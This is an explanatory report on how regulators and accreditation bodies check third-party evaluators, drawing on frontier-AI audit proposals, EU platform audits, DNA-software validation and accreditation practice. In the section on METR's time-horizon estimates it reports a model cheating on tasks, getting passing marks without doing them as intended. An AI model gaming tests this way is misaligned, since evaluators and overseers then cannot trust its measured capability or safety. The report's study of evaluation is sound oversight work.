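# How regulators check third-party evaluators' readings of shared safety standards

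## Standards, evaluators and the bodies that check them

In third-party evaluation, an evaluator judges a company, or something the company makes, against a written standard. The evaluator is an organisation independent of the company, such as an audit firm that checks company accounts or a laboratory that tests medical devices or security products. Lawmakers and companies are now building the same arrangement for developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A shared standard is any law, technical standard or code that several evaluators apply to different clients.

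The arrangement has three layers. The developer does the work and claims that it meets the standard. The evaluator examines the work and gives a verdict. A third body checks the evaluator. This is either the regulator, the public authority that is responsible for the rule and can act on breaches, or an accreditation body, which formally attests that an evaluator is competent and keeps it under review. The checking body needs to know whether a different evaluator would have reached the same verdict on the same facts, and whether the verdict was right, but it cannot learn either from a single evaluation report.

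American financial audit has all three layers. A listed company prepares its accounts, an audit firm gives an opinion on them, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the audit firm. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The comparison with finance holds for the structure but is weaker for the standards, because accountants have had generations to argue over what their rules mean, while Brundage and colleagues call the standards for AI companies' dealings with outside assessors nascent.

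Regulators leave the judging to evaluators partly because they lack the staff to do it themselves. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors so that the public does not have to rely entirely on governments' technical expertise, capacity and agility. Using evaluators also saves regulators money, since the developer usually hires and pays the evaluator, though this raises a worry about independence. Regulators may also have to work quickly. In November 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced a bill that would give the National Security Agency 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to review a powerful model before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a different framework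 with a similar deadline, and concludes that such a review constrains developers only in proportion to the agency's capacity.

There are arguments against delegation. The Institute for Security and Technology also notes that there are roughly five frontier labs, few enough that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than one by a private profession that would have to start from scratch. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government review. Both arguments are strong while the rule covers a handful of giant developers, but they would be much weaker if it covered hundreds of companies, as is usual in accounting and product safety.

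### From a requirement to a verdict

A regulator that delegates evaluation is still responsible for the rule, so it has to understand how an evaluator gets from the words of a requirement to a verdict. For example, a developer might write in its safety framework, which sets out how it will manage severe risks, "We test each new model for dangerous capabilities before release." An evaluator goes through six steps to decide whether the developer kept that promise.

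1. Scope. The evaluator decides what the sentence covers. A model that only the developer's own staff use may or may not count as released, and a retrained version of last spring's model may or may not count as new.
2. Criterion. The evaluator turns the sentence into a statement that is true or false of the case, for example "the results of every listed test existed when the first customer got access".
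3. Test. The evaluator chooses how to find out: read the logs, interview the engineers, or run some of the tests again.
4. Evidence. The evaluator collects what the tests yield and decides how far to trust it.
5. Pass mark. The evaluator decides how much shortfall the requirement tolerates.
6. Conclusion. The evaluator combines the findings into a verdict and words the report.

An evaluator's reading of a requirement is its view of what scope, test, evidence and pass mark the requirement demands in a given case. Every step involves some judgement. Checking whether a log has a timestamp takes little, but setting the scope takes much more and can decide the verdict before testing starts. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, tests within it and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Brundage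 and colleagues call a related mistake the "abstraction error": an evaluator examines one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the organisation's overall risk.

Evaluators also have to use judgement about evidence, because they can rarely verify everything a developer tells them. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and at the highest, it can rule out materially significant deception. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. Two evaluators may therefore give the same verdict based on very different evidence.

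Standards tend not to specify what counts as a pass. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that a law Illinois enacted in July 2026 requires an auditor to state whether a developer has "substantially complied". The following hypothetical case applies that phrase to a safety framework.

A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, has published a framework in which it promises to run twelve tests for dangerous capabilities before it releases a model. It ran eleven on time. It ran the twelfth, which measures how much the model helps someone attack industrial control systems, nine days after release because the test equipment had failed. The model scored well below the danger threshold. Two auditors review the same records.

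Auditor A asks whether the framework as a whole served its purpose of keeping dangerous models off the market. Larkfield ran every test, though one was late. No dangerous model reached the market, and managers recorded the delay and fixed its cause. A finds that Larkfield substantially complied and lists the late test as a point for improvement.

Auditor B finds that Larkfield did not substantially comply, based on the word "before". The tests exist to inform the decision to release, and a result that arrives nine days later cannot inform it. Larkfield did not know during those nine days whether its model was safe in this respect, so B treats the good result as luck when judging compliance.

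The two auditors disagree about the criterion (every test done, or every test done in time to matter) and about the pass mark, though neither got a fact wrong or skipped a step. The word "substantially" does not specify a pass mark, and eleven out of twelve is about 92 per cent, which clears a mark of 90 but misses one of 95. If the late test had revealed a dangerous capability, A would probably have agreed with B, and if it had merely duplicated one of the other eleven, B might have overlooked the delay. But an official who receives only the two verdicts, one pass and one failure, cannot tell whether an auditor was careless, was too close to the client, or took "before" more seriously than the other did.

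### Competence, independence and reading

It is one question whether an evaluator is competent, another whether it is independent, and a third whether it reads the standard properly. Discussions of AI oversight often use a single word, such as "qualified" or "credible", to cover all three.

An evaluator's competence is specific to a field. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a workshop held that year, at which Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described the lack of clear frameworks for deciding which evaluators are trustworthy and in what areas. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand model behaviour and attack scenarios, from assurance professionals, who have experience with internal controls and supporting evidence. Neither background automatically qualifies a person for the whole job. An excellent malware tester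 may never have had to decide what "substantially" means in a standard, and an experienced accountant may not notice that a capability test was too easy.

Independence concerns who can put pressure on the evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists it separately from expertise and rules out, among other things, equity in the company under evaluation. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* notes that researchers and evaluators have also worried that AI companies influence outside reviews by restricting publication and controlling access. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that Trump administration officials distrusted the groups best suited to the work because of their ideological leanings, in particular their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose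 supporters generally favour slower AI development.

That last complaint shows why people merge the questions. An evaluator with a strong view about AI risk might well set a stricter pass mark, so bias would show up in how the evaluator reads the standard. But a strict reading doesn't prove bias, since Auditor B could have no view about AI and simply take the word "before" literally. In the invented case, both auditors may be highly skilled and have no ties to Larkfield, yet at most one can be right about whether it substantially complied.

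Each question also needs different evidence. A regulator can learn about competence from qualifications and trial tasks, and about independence from contracts and shareholdings. To learn how an evaluator reads a standard, it needs the evaluator's reasoning in actual cases, or several evaluators' verdicts on the same case. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives Anthropic's full list of conditions for an evaluator: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. An evaluator could meet all four conditions and still misread a standard.

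### Consistency and correctness

Evaluators are consistent when they reach the same verdict on the same facts, and correct when they reach the verdict that the standard, properly understood, requires. The table shows the combinations, with Larkfield's late test as the example. It assumes that a body with the authority to decide has ruled that a late test breaks the promise, but that the developer can make up for it by reporting the delay at once.

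| | Someone gives the correct verdict | Nobody gives the correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators agree | All find a breach that prompt reporting can cure. | All accept the late test as full compliance. Everyone agrees and everyone is wrong. |
| Evaluators disagree | One finds a curable breach and another finds full compliance. The result depends on whom the developer hired. | One finds full compliance and another a breach that nothing can cure. |

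Two evaluators sometimes disagree and are both wrong (the bottom right-hand cell), because real verdicts come with scopes, conditions and degrees. If the only possible verdicts were yes and no, one evaluator would have to be right and that cell would be empty.

The top right-hand cell, where evaluators agree on a wrong verdict, is difficult for a regulator because nothing looks amiss. How likely it is depends on where the evaluators' mistakes come from. Suppose, for illustration, that two evaluators each read a yes-or-no requirement correctly nine times in ten and make their mistakes independently. In 100 cases, they will on average both be right in 81 and both be wrong in 1, so about one in 82 of their agreed verdicts is wrong. Now suppose both follow the same training manual, and the manual is wrong one time in ten. They agree in every case, and one agreed verdict in ten is wrong. Agreement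 is decent evidence of correctness when mistakes are independent but almost worthless when they come from a shared manual, even though the regulator would see more of it.

Evaluators in a small field are likely to share manuals, clients and former colleagues. A regulator that rewarded only consistency could make matters worse by moving them all towards the same mistake. Judging whether a verdict is correct requires an outside reference, ultimately someone with the authority to decide what the requirement means. Until that person decides, one can say at most that A's and B's verdicts are both defensible.

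### Who checks the evaluators of AI developers

The top layer is new or missing in most of the main AI arrangements. California has gone furthest among the American states. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill on how verification organisations may assess AI systems and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors. The table shows the arrangements as of early December 2026.

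| Arrangement | Who checks the evaluators |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | National authorities designate and monitor notified bodies, the evaluators that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state, through a registry with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | No dedicated body in Levi and colleagues' summary; two state offices receive the audit reports, and the audit duty starts in 2028. |
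| Voluntary US commitments (White House accord) | No outside body; a committee of the company's own board receives the auditor's reports. |

The EU entry covers products that contain AI, such as medical devices, but not frontier developers' general-purpose models, which the European Commission supervises directly.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page document that President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It has four parts: internal controls on models, an internal team to ensure that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. According to CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*, the auditor's task is to assess whether the company's control and monitoring systems operate as intended. This task is narrow, because a control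 can operate as the company intended and still be too weak.

The accord has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to set standards themselves. Desai objects that the accord does not say who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry rules for assessors, but her description of the gap fits the other accounts of the text.

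A timetable followed in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will aim to meet by the January date to review compliance. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will apply. If each company writes its own standards, auditors will have no shared standard to apply, and their verdicts will not be comparable.

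It is unclear whether anyone in government will review the auditors' work. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing Trump suggested about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". A few days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force under four senior officials. According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), its job is to coordinate federal policy and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, and the duties listed do not include reviewing audits.

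The public knows more about Anthropic's evaluators than about any others. In October the company named METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, along with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they are justified. SecureBio does more limited reviews and needs the company's consent to publish, according to Infobae. Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. METR has similar access but lacks the examiners' authority, because they work for the regulator and are backed by law, whereas Anthropic chose METR and set the terms of its work.

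Congress may still add the missing layer of oversight. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July, would set uniform national standards for independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It had not become law by early December, and Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) lists who would license and pay the auditors among the questions for the next Congress.

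## How evaluators come to read the same standard differently

Much of the public evidence on how evaluators read a shared standard comes from audits of online platforms in Europe. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law, sets duties in areas such as advertising, the removal of posts and the protection of children. Under Article 37, every platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must have an independent auditor check its compliance each year, and must publish the auditor's report. The European Commission receives the reports and enforces the Act. These audits are fairly similar to evaluations of AI developers, because many of the duties concern machine-learning systems that change constantly, and auditors have no settled practice for testing them.

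The auditor gives each duty one of three conclusions. "Positive" means the platform complies, "positive with comments" means it complies but could do better, and "negative" means it does not comply. An auditor that lacks the evidence to decide can decline to give a conclusion. The Commission's audit rules require "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute certainty, yet for most duties they prescribe no methods or benchmarks. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) studied the nineteen reports of the first round, which the platforms published in late 2024. She found that the auditors had to set the standard as well as apply it. When the Commission consulted on the rules, large audit firms had objected to auditors setting the standard, arguing that it would make platforms harder to compare and might weaken the auditors' independence.

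### Eight audits of one duty

Article 26(2) of the Act concerns paid promotion by users, such as an influencer praising a face cream for money. The platform must give users a way to declare that a post is commercial, and must show the declaration clearly to other users. In *DSA Audits*, Annabell compared how auditors checked this duty on eight social media platforms. The accounting firm EY audited five of them (Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Snapchat and YouTube). Two other accounting firms audited one each, Deloitte LinkedIn and KPMG TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X.

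All eight auditors' reports found compliance, four of them with comments, but the work behind these findings varied a great deal. The only procedure common to all eight audits was questioning the managers or staff responsible. Seven of the platforms have a switch or similar tool for declaring a commercial post, and the auditors opened it on all seven. They checked how visible the tool was on five platforms, its code on five, and whether the label appeared in the languages of the EU's member states on two. Only Deloitte gave a sample size, which was one video.

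EY's five audits also differed among themselves. At YouTube, EY noticed that people who upload videos from the mobile app cannot use the tool the way desktop users can. At Facebook and Instagram, it reported inspecting the "surfaces" where users can label posts, but did not list them. Its Pinterest report omits the platform's own "paid partnership" label. EY advised Facebook to keep a register of every place where commercial posts appear, but gave no such advice to other platforms with a similar mix of formats. Annabell could not tell whether the platforms' cooperation, the agreed scope or EY's own habits explained the differences.

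The auditors' agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Earlier research by Annabell and her colleagues found the disclosure tools on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube too hard to find or too hard to see. If that finding is right and the law requires tools to be easier to find or see, the auditors all agreed and were all wrong. But Article 26(2) does not specify how easy a tool must be to find, and the auditors proposed no threshold in any of the eight reports. One could therefore argue that the law requires little and the platforms complied.

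### Undefined terms and the client's own definitions

When a platform removes or restricts a post, it must send a copy of its statement of reasons to a public database "without undue delay". The Commission has not said how long that is. According to Zornetta, YouTube set itself a limit of four days, and its auditor found that 14 per cent of the statements missed it. The online retailer Zalando sent some of its statements several weeks late, and Deloitte wrote that this could not count as "without undue delay". The auditors rated both platforms partly compliant. But Deloitte relied on its own reading of the phrase, while YouTube's auditor applied a limit that YouTube had chosen. If YouTube had chosen ten days instead, some or all of the late statements would have met the limit without being sent any sooner.

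Platforms supplied many such definitions. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, collected the ones that concern recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos each user sees. The Act requires a "directly and easily accessible" option for users to change how the system chooses for them. Facebook took the phrase to mean entry points that are intuitive, reliable and easy to find. Snapchat took it to mean the tools are available to all users. Pinterest said the option must first appear as a pop-up and be one click away. TikTok's definition is blacked out in the published report. An option five menus deep could satisfy Snapchat's definition but not Pinterest's, and EY audited both companies.

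For *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel read most of the first-round audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, looking for where auditors explain how they interpret the law. His main example was EY's audit of Facebook. For each duty, EY's criterion was the text of the Act, followed by any definition supplied by Meta, Facebook's owner. EY and Meta agreed in their contract that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and in its report EY left Meta to define ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no passage in which EY interpreted the Act in substance or called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

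Some of those definitions matter a lot. The Act tells platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook's threshold starts at seven infringements in a year, which bring a 24-hour regional block. Holznagel considers this surprisingly gentle. A different auditor might have agreed with him, but EY's task under the contract did not include judging whether the threshold was strict enough.

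The Commission's rules are partly responsible, because they require auditors to define their criteria from information that includes the platform's benchmarks. Holznagel thinks this can only mean using compatible metrics. He argues that any wider reading would have the auditor check whether the platform obeys its own version of the law. He seems right. A company that adopts a strict definition, as Pinterest did, also runs a higher risk of a bad verdict than a competitor with a loose one, so companies have a reason to write loose definitions if auditors accept whatever they receive.

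### Open pass marks

Auditors can agree on what a term means and still disagree about how much shortfall to accept. Article 42(2) requires large platforms to publish the qualifications of their content moderators and the accuracy of their moderation in each official EU language. Zornetta describes how auditors treated incomplete disclosures. Booking.com left out the accuracy rates for five languages and did not disclose qualifications. Deloitte considered the omissions material, stopped testing and found the company non-compliant. Snapchat and YouTube did not give accuracy figures by language, and EY found them partly compliant. Amazon arranged its figures by national store instead of by language, and KPMG also found it partly compliant.

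Booking.com's gap looks no worse than Snapchat's on accuracy figures alone, yet Booking.com failed. The missing qualifications may explain the difference, or Deloitte may have set a higher pass mark. Auditors must assess whether a platform's report is free from "material error or omission", but the audit rules do not define "material", so they do not establish which explanation is right.

An auditor's pass mark also determines what it concludes when it cannot verify something. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, noticed that KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where the auditor admitted that it could not verify something. EY gave YouTube and Meta's platforms positive conclusions on questions that seemed about as hard to verify. An auditor that admits gaps in its evidence may therefore give its client a worse result than one that does not. This pattern rests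 on very few cases, but it should worry anyone who compares platforms by their scores.

### Choice of procedure

Solarova and her colleagues studied four first-round reports, totaling about 180 pages, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They chose three sets of rules that auditors cannot check by reading documents alone. Two of the researchers read every report independently, and the team then compared what each auditor had done for each duty.

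| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can control their recommendations | Compared the system's output before and after a change of settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole audit period |
| No advertising based on profiles of users whom the platform is reasonably certain are minors | Reported that it had validated the sorting of minors from adults, without giving a method or an accuracy figure | Accepted the user's stated age as "reasonable certainty" | Did not examine how TikTok determines age |
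| No advertising targeted by sensitive data such as health or politics | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Relied on a contract that made another party responsible for the data | Tested whether the system blocked advertisements with banned keywords |

The procedures in each row test different things. If a button on a settings page did nothing, the check on Facebook would still pass it because the button exists and users can find it, but the check on YouTube would catch it because the recommendations would stay the same. In the third row, a keyword filter can stop an advertisement that names an illness, but it cannot detect an advertiser who reaches the same patients through their browsing habits.

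Chapman's comparison shows further differences between audits. At Pinterest, EY inspected documentation and code to see whether a user's choice affected the system. At Snapchat, it checked whether the company had tested and approved a sample of its recommender systems under its own policies. FTI planned a fuller test at X but lacked the resources to carry it out. Chapman judges the YouTube procedure the most robust and suggests that other auditors adopt it.

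An auditor can follow a sensible procedure and still miss a breach if it has not worked out what the duty is for. Large platforms must offer a version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting after users chose it. EY did not treat this as a problem in its reports. According to Holznagel, EY had no reason to check whether the choice lasted because it never spelled out that the law requires an effective choice.

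### Scope

The translated labels are a simple example of a difference in scope. EY checked them at Facebook and Instagram, but most auditors evidently did not think Article 26(2) required it. FTI read the article more broadly at X, remarking that the company could detect undisclosed advertising only through user reports. Annabell thinks FTI read too much into the article, which requires platforms to provide a disclosure tool but not to catch people who fail to use it.

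Holistic AI, the specialist firm that audited Wikipedia, found that the site followed the Commission's template for transparency reports. No other auditor assessed that provision, and Zornetta points out that the template was not yet in force. Some firms also left whole duties out of scope. EY and KPMG, for example, declined to judge matters that the Commission was investigating.

An audit with a narrow scope can also miss a contradiction. In its transparency report, X listed 19,828 posts or accounts that it had acted on by automated means for breaching its terms. Researchers who searched the public database found no statements from X that mentioned automated means. FTI still found X fully compliant with the duty to submit statements. Zornetta infers that FTI checked whether X was submitting statements but did not compare them with the company's other figures.

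Sometimes the law lets a company decide whether it is covered. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) discusses New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software. Earlier research had found that the law's wording leaves employers considerable freedom to decide whether it applies to their software. An employer who wrongly decides that it doesn't will not hire an auditor, so checking auditors' work would not reveal the mistake.

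### How much the platforms themselves explain

In none of the platform studies did two auditors judge the same platform over the same period, so some of the spread in their verdicts may come from differences between the platforms. Pinterest and X, for example, are different products, and auditors would reasonably test them differently. Solarova and her colleagues claim that the choice of metric changes the verdict even on identical systems. Their four reports make that plausible but cannot demonstrate it, because they include no case of two auditors judging identical systems.

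The studies also rely on what the platforms published. Confidential annexes may describe tests that outsiders have never seen, and a thorough audit can produce a thin report. Solarova and her colleagues could not verify that the auditors did what they described, and doubted that confidentiality agreements would let auditors talk to them. They advocate a different method, in which simulated users visit a platform and record what its algorithms show them. This may have made them quick to see technical gaps, as they partly acknowledge. Their sample is also small, given that Annabell found eight social media reports from the same round.

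Even the count of verdicts is uncertain. Zornetta's overall tally lists eleven of the nineteen platforms, including Zalando, as having failed no duty, but her more detailed table records a failure at Zalando. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) lists Wikipedia as the only platform without a negative conclusion in the same round. The individual cases are therefore more reliable than the totals.

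The problem persisted in the second round. KPMG, which audits some of these platforms itself, analysed 23 reports and found that positive conclusions had risen from 72 to 79 per cent while negative ones had fallen from 11 to 6 per cent. It also found that auditors were inconsistent about disclosing how they had tested each duty. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any platform within a year. Readers cannot tell from such percentages whether a platform changed its conduct or its auditor interpreted the standard differently.

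The best evidence that readings diverge comes from comparing EY's audits of different platforms. One firm did these audits under one law in one year, so differences in training or professional standards are unlikely to explain much. For the same duty, EY compared outputs at YouTube and inspected an interface at Facebook. It also used different definitions of "directly and easily accessible" because its clients had written different ones. These comparisons show that positive conclusions on two platforms can rest on different questions, but they don't prove that two auditors would have given the same platform opposite verdicts.

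### A standard that allows weak audits

A study from forensic science isolates the effect of a standard's wording. American crime laboratories use software to interpret mixtures of DNA from several people. The software produces a likelihood ratio, a measure of how strongly a sample points to a suspect. A laboratory has to validate the software before using it in real cases, and in 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published a standard for this validation, ASB 018. Jin and her colleagues infer from the standard and an accompanying factsheet that its purpose is to establish for which kinds of sample the software is reliable enough to use.

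Jin and her colleagues collected five validation reports, more than 280 pages, from four laboratories that use the program STRmix. They listed the standard's requirements and searched each report for passages that could satisfy them, choosing the most permissive interpretation where the wording was ambiguous. All five reports could count as compliant on that reading, but none met the standard's aims.

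The reports also differed from one another. To test whether repeated runs of the program give stable results, the Maryland State Police used one sample and New York City's laboratory used eight. In their main accuracy tests, Maryland used 17 five-person mixtures and New York used 40. The standard requires "sufficient" studies without specifying a number. An analyst also has to estimate how many people contributed to a mixture before running the program. New York's analysts underestimated this number for 25 of the 40 five-person mixtures, which caused some of the program's errors. Maryland gave the program the true number, so its error rates don't reflect this common mistake. A judge comparing the two reports might therefore wrongly conclude that Maryland's system was safer.

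Jin and her colleagues trace these gaps to the drafting.

- Verbs such as "address" and "consider" let a laboratory comply with very little testing. A laboratory must consider the effect of a wrong estimate of contributors, for example, but need not measure it.
- The standard lists accuracy and the analyst's inputs as separate items, so a laboratory can study each without asking how one affects the other.
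- The definition of the system covers software and hardware and omits the analyst.
- No requirement makes the laboratory state in advance what performance it would accept. Maryland found that the program missed true contributors in up to 16 per cent of tests in some conditions, and concluded that it had performed "as expected".
- The standard speaks of finding the software's "limitations" but does not define the word or require a laboratory to list any. None of the five reports used the program's errors to rule out a type of sample.

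Weak validation matters because courts rely on validation. In one federal case, the judge counted the software's compliance with this and other standards as a reason to admit the evidence.

The comparison with third-party evaluation is only partial. The laboratories were validating software they wanted to use, so they were not independent evaluators, and in at least one case the developer had prepared the summary and data. Only the Maryland report claims to comply with ASB 018, and three of the five are older than the standard. The sample is tiny, given that 91 American laboratories reportedly use STRmix, and two of its authors often testify as experts in cases involving such software. A strict assessor might also have failed reports that the researchers passed. The study therefore shows what the wording permits but not what an accreditation body would accept, though the former is more useful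 to someone drafting an AI standard.

### One model, three results

In AI testing, even a single evaluator can reach very different results. METR, the non-profit that also reviews Anthropic, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it reported time horizons of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate depends on how one scores attempts in which the model cheated, meaning that it got a passing mark without doing the task as intended.

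For example, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It completes four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 57 per cent (four out of seven) if the evaluator discards the cheated attempts, and 70 per cent if the evaluator counts cheating as success. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent, so these tasks are beyond its horizon under the first scoring rule and within it under the other two.

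If a safety standard required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would need them under two of METR's three values but not under the third. Different facts about different platforms can't explain this split, because all three values are for one model and come from one evaluator. The right way to count cheating depends on the standard's purpose. Someone who wants to know how much honest work a model can do has good reason to count cheating as failure, but a regulator worried about what a model might achieve by any means may be less willing to do so. A standard that only required evaluators to measure the model's time horizon would leave that choice to them.

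### The case for leaving room

The Commission left methods open so that good practice could develop. The main argument for this is that different systems need different tests. Solarova and her colleagues, despite their criticism, accept that a rigid framework could not keep up with varied platforms and changing algorithms. Chapman thinks early variety helps because regulators can see what works before they set fixed rules. Holznagel goes further and calls differing interpretations an asset. He compares auditors to courts of first instance, which often disagree about a new law before a consensus forms.

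Some of the cases support giving evaluators latitude. X had no disclosure tool for FTI to inspect, so FTI had to ask whether hashtags were good enough. A crime laboratory that never handles five-person mixtures has no reason to test them. The comparison of outputs at YouTube also supports latitude, because a checklist written before the first audits might have required every evaluator to use the weaker interface check.

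Other cases are much harder to defend in this way. Facebook and YouTube both let users adjust their recommendations, but the published reports don't explain why EY tested the effect on only one of them. Every platform sends its statements to the same database, so there is little reason to let each company's preference decide what "without undue delay" means. None of the five validation reports justified its sample size, though differences between laboratories might justify different sizes.

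Holznagel's comparison with courts also depends on evaluators giving reasons for their readings, which most of these audits did not do. Judges give reasons, so other judges can see where they disagree and a higher court can choose between their readings. EY's contract with Meta excluded legal interpretation, so only its verdicts can be compared. FTI did slightly better in its audit of X, where it judged the clarity of the terms and conditions with named readability tests and disclosed the benchmark.

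Jin and her colleagues suggest that a standard could stay flexible but be less vague if it required each evaluator to state, before testing, which cases the evaluation covers and what result would count as a failure. Two evaluators could still choose different thresholds, but a regulator would be able to see the difference and ask about it. METR's three values are useful for the same reason, since a reader can see how each scoring rule affects the answer.

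However, stating a threshold does not make it a good one. YouTube's four-day threshold and Facebook's seven-infringement threshold were both written down, but the auditors' reports still could not establish whether the law allowed them.

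## Admitting evaluators: accreditation, designation and witnessed assessments

As the platform audits show, it is often unclear from published reports how an evaluator interpreted a standard. Some authorities therefore try to find out earlier, when they decide whether to let the evaluator do the work. One route is accreditation for a stated kind of work. Another is designation, in which a public authority permits an evaluator to carry out evaluations under a particular law. Authorities often designate an evaluator largely because an accreditation body has already examined it, so the quality of accreditation matters even where a government makes the final decision.

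### The accreditation cycle

Accreditation bodies around the world follow ISO/IEC 17011, a standard last revised in 2017, when they accredit testing laboratories, inspectors, certifiers and other evaluators. Suppose Auditor A, who accepted Larkfield's late safety test as substantial compliance, applies for accreditation to audit AI developers' safety frameworks.

1. Application. Auditor A states which evaluations it wants to do and which standards it will apply. The accreditation body checks whether it has assessors who know the field. So far it learns only what A claims to be able to do.
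2. Document review. Assessors read A's manual, its methods and its rules on conflicts of interest. If the manual tells staff to pass any client whose framework served its purpose as a whole, the assessors have found A's reading. If it tells staff to use professional judgement, they have not.
3. Office visit. Assessors interview staff, check training records and complaints, and open some finished files. Most of this concerns competence and procedure. A reading can come out in an interview, for example if an assessor asks what A would do about a test that a client ran nine days late. It can also come out in the files, provided that A wrote down its reasons.
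4. Witnessed assessment. Assessors go with A's team to a client and watch without taking part. They hear which questions the team asks and see what it does with an awkward fact.
5. Decision. The assessors report any failings and A corrects them. People who took no part in the assessment then grant or refuse accreditation. They know about A's readings only what the assessors wrote down.
6. Surveillance. The accreditation body keeps A under review for the rest of the cycle, which can last up to five years. It must assess a sample of A's accredited work at least every two years, and may then see A handle questions that had not come up before.
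7. Renewal. Before the cycle ends, assessors go through all the requirements again, using what they have learned along the way. They can notice that A has become more lenient if earlier assessors recorded how strict it used to be.

Document review, the office visit, witnessing and the later assessments that repeat them can therefore all reveal an evaluator's reading. But assessors can do little about a reading they disagree with, because they record a failing when an evaluator breaches a requirement of its accreditation, and those requirements mostly concern competence, impartiality and procedure. An assessor who would have failed Larkfield can ask A for its reasons, and can object if A ignored its own manual or treated two similar clients differently. If A's staff know the field, follow the manual and give sensible reasons, the assessor has no requirement to cite against them, unless a body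 with the authority to decide has already ruled on what "substantially complied" means.

### What a witness can see

An assessor who witnesses an evaluation can notice questions that nobody asked, while working papers contain only what the evaluator thought worth recording. For example, an assessor who watched EY check Facebook's recommendation settings could have asked afterwards why nobody changed a setting to see whether the recommendations changed too. The answer would have shown whether EY thought the law required only a visible setting, or wanted to test the setting's effect but could not.

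The main weakness of witnessed assessments is that they cover few cases. Suppose one client in ten has run a safety test late, and Auditor A wrongly excuses the delay every time. Assessors who witness three audits of randomly chosen clients have a 27 per cent chance of seeing the mistake (1 − 0.9³). If A makes it in only half of such cases, the chance falls to about 14 per cent (1 − 0.95³). Ten witnessed audits would have a 65 per cent chance of including a client with a late test, but few accreditation bodies could afford to send assessors to that many audits by one evaluator.

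An accreditation body can improve these odds by choosing which clients' audits it watches. If it knows that a developer missed a deadline or changed its framework halfway through the year, it can ask to watch that developer's audit. It may learn more from one well-chosen audit than from several routine ones, but it can no longer use the results to estimate how often A makes mistakes across all its clients.

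The evaluator also knows that it is being watched. It may send its best people, prepare more thoroughly and take larger samples than usual, so a witnessed audit is poor evidence of how careful it normally is. Witnessing is more likely to reveal a sincere misreading of the standard than deliberate leniency. An auditor who sincerely believes that a late test is acceptable has no reason to hide this from an assessor, but one who knows better, and is usually lenient to keep clients happy, will probably be strict during a witnessed audit.

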